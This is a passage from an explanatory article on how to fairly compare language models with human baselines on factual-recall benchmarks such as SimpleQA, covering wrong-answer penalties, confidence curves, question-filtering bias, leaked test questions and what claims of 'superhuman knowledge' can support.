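which is zero when r equals the threshold for that penalty, so the line is at 50% for a penalty of 1 and at 75% for a penalty of 3. Above the line, answering more questions at the same accuracy raises the score. Below it, every further attempt makes things worse. Four of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested are above the 50% line (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4), and none is above 75%. Typical *Jeopardy!* winners clear both on their own questions. The show takes away the value of a clue for a wrong response, which is a penalty of 1, and players who were right 85% to 95% of the time had plenty of room to take more risks.

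Each annotator is worth plotting as a separate dot, as IBM did with its winners. The invented group's pooled result would be at 20.7% and 29.0%, which matches none of its three members. With 60 annotators, the dots form a cloud, and readers can see whether a model is outside it or just off-center within it. The dots should differ in size or shade if some people attempted very few questions, like annotator C, whose 50% comes from four answers.

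IBM's chart showed Watson as a curve because Watson attached a confidence to every answer, so its engineers could calculate its accuracy if it answered only the 10% of questions it was most confident about, the top 20%, and so on. Researchers who collect confidence ratings in a human baseline can draw the same kind of curve for people. For the imaginary well-read annotator from the discussion of thresholds, accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 95% when attempting 4% of them to 11.2% when attempting all of them.

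Claude Opus 4 and Annotator A attempted different shares of the questions, so their two dots don't show whether Opus would have been right more than 60% of the time if it had answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about. If both have curves, the researcher can compare their accuracy at the same attempt rate. A model whose curve is above the human one everywhere is more accurate whenever the two attempt the same share of questions.

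### How the choice of questions tilts the comparison

All this assumes that the questions are fair to both sides. SimpleQA's are tilted in two directions at once.

Adversarial collection lowers the scores of the GPT-4 models used in it and probably of their close relatives. It may lower people's scores a little too, because the rejected questions would have included many of the more famous facts. Suppose that a model can answer 700 of 1,000 draft questions correctly and a person can answer 80. The writers drop 600 that the model answered correctly, including 60 that the person could also answer. On the remaining 400 questions, the model scores 25% and the person 5%. The model's lead shrinks from 62 points to 20 only because the set of questions changed.

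Results from SimpleQA Verified partly fit the idea that filtering questions with particular models lowers the scores of those models and their successors. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their filter. Across the 13 models they tested, the average F-score hardly changed from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.4 and 4.0 points, while o4-mini gained 2.9. All four changes were statistically significant. Google's models fit the idea less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point.

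A few points matter when ranking models, but they would hardly matter when comparing models with people who know 5% of the answers. The first filter may have had a larger effect, but there is no unfiltered set of drafts to measure it against. Filters also become outdated. Fable 5.1 had about the same correct rate on both versions of AA-Omniscience, although most models scored lower after Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions. The company also added new questions and repaired faulty ones, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of removing the easy questions.

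The other bias works against people, because the questions come from web pages, which developers also use to train models. People know many things that someone writing questions from web pages would not come across, such as which bus route was cancelled last spring or how a particular machine at work behaves when it is cold. Much of this would be hard to turn into a benchmark. But facts that people share and talk about, from school lessons to television, could have filled a benchmark, and SimpleQA's question writers had no reason to look for them. Quiz questions come closer to testing this shared knowledge, and five French speakers beat the models on the six French quiz topics where the models did worst.

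Researchers can't calculate how far the filter and the web sourcing offset each other, but considering both can still help in judging a particular result. If one of the GPT-4 models used in the filter beats people on SimpleQA, the filter can't be the reason, since it worked against the model, but the web sourcing could be. A researcher can check this by asking annotators from another group to write questions about things they know without looking them up, verifying the answers, and giving those questions to both the people and the model in addition to SimpleQA.

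### Leaked questions

Leaked answers raise models' scores, although SimpleQA is supposed to measure facts that models learned from other sources, such as Wikipedia. Its questions and answers have been public since 2024, so a developer may have trained a model on them, perhaps unintentionally. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct and notes the suspicion beside the model's SimpleQA Verified results.

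If a model would get a share c of the questions right without the leak and has memorised the answers to a share l of them, its score becomes c + l(1 − c), assuming the leak is as likely to cover questions it already knew as any others. Memorising a tenth of the key would raise a true score of 40% to 46%, and a true score of 5% to 14.5%. The second increase would turn a tie with ordinary adults into a clear win. Memorisation, like annotators looking up answers, inflates low scores the most.

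Private questions are the usual remedy. For the new version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 questions it had made public in the old version, then released a new public set. At the launch in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

The comparison shows that the two sets are equally hard, so if a model scores much higher on the public questions than on the other set in a year's time, the most likely explanation is a leak. It doesn't prove that models don't memorise published questions, because if the public questions were new at launch, no model had had time to train on them.

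SimpleQA has no private set of questions, but a researcher can make a substitute by having question writers produce 200 new ones under the original rules, including the filter, which should use models about as strong as the original ones. Annotators and the model then answer both the old and new questions. If the model scores 60% on the old questions and 45% on the new ones, while people score 5% on both, the public score was probably inflated. A drop of only a few points isn't evidence of inflation, because the two sets probably differ slightly in difficulty and people's scores are too close to zero to reveal the difference.

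### When "superhuman knowledge" holds up

Suppose a model answers 60% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and ordinary adults in a properly run baseline answer 5%. We could fairly conclude that the model recalls far more of these facts than most adults do. If some participants looked up answers, the human score would be too high and the true gap even larger. Leaked questions could explain the whole gap only if they made up more than half of the benchmark.

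The phrase "superhuman knowledge" implies more than that. It suggests that the model beats the best people as well as typical ones, which could only be shown with a baseline of trivia champions or specialists in each topic. It also suggests general knowledge, but the questions cover short facts that a writer found online. Finally, it suggests reliability, which the correct rate doesn't measure. If the model got the other 40% wrong, people who got only 5% wrong would score higher at any wrong-answer penalty above about 1.6.

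Average scores can't show whether a model can answer the questions that people can, even when the model scores much higher. On 260 questions, an annotator who scores 5% answers 13 correctly, and a model that scores 60% answers 156 correctly. The model might get all 13 of the annotator's questions right, or only six. A researcher who has both sets of answers can count the overlap and publish the share of questions people answered correctly that the model got wrong. A high share would mean that the model complements people more than it replaces them, regardless of their total scores.

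Careful wording can't make a human score on SimpleQA comparable to a model's score on AA-Omniscience, or a correct rate comparable to an F-score, which measures something different. If a model's developer has published only the correct rate, a researcher who needs the F-score usually has to run the model again.

The comparisons that hold up give both sides the same questions and the same instruction, and report how often each was right and how often each was wrong. With invented figures, such a result might read:

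Sixty graduates living in Britain and one model answered the same 260 SimpleQA questions from memory. They lost one point for each wrong answer and none for "I don't know." The graduates averaged 6% right and 5% wrong, while the model got 40% right and 25% wrong.

At the stated penalty, the model scores 15 points and the graduates score 1. Readers who consider mistakes more serious can apply a higher penalty, and the graduates would have scored higher than the model at any penalty above 1.7.
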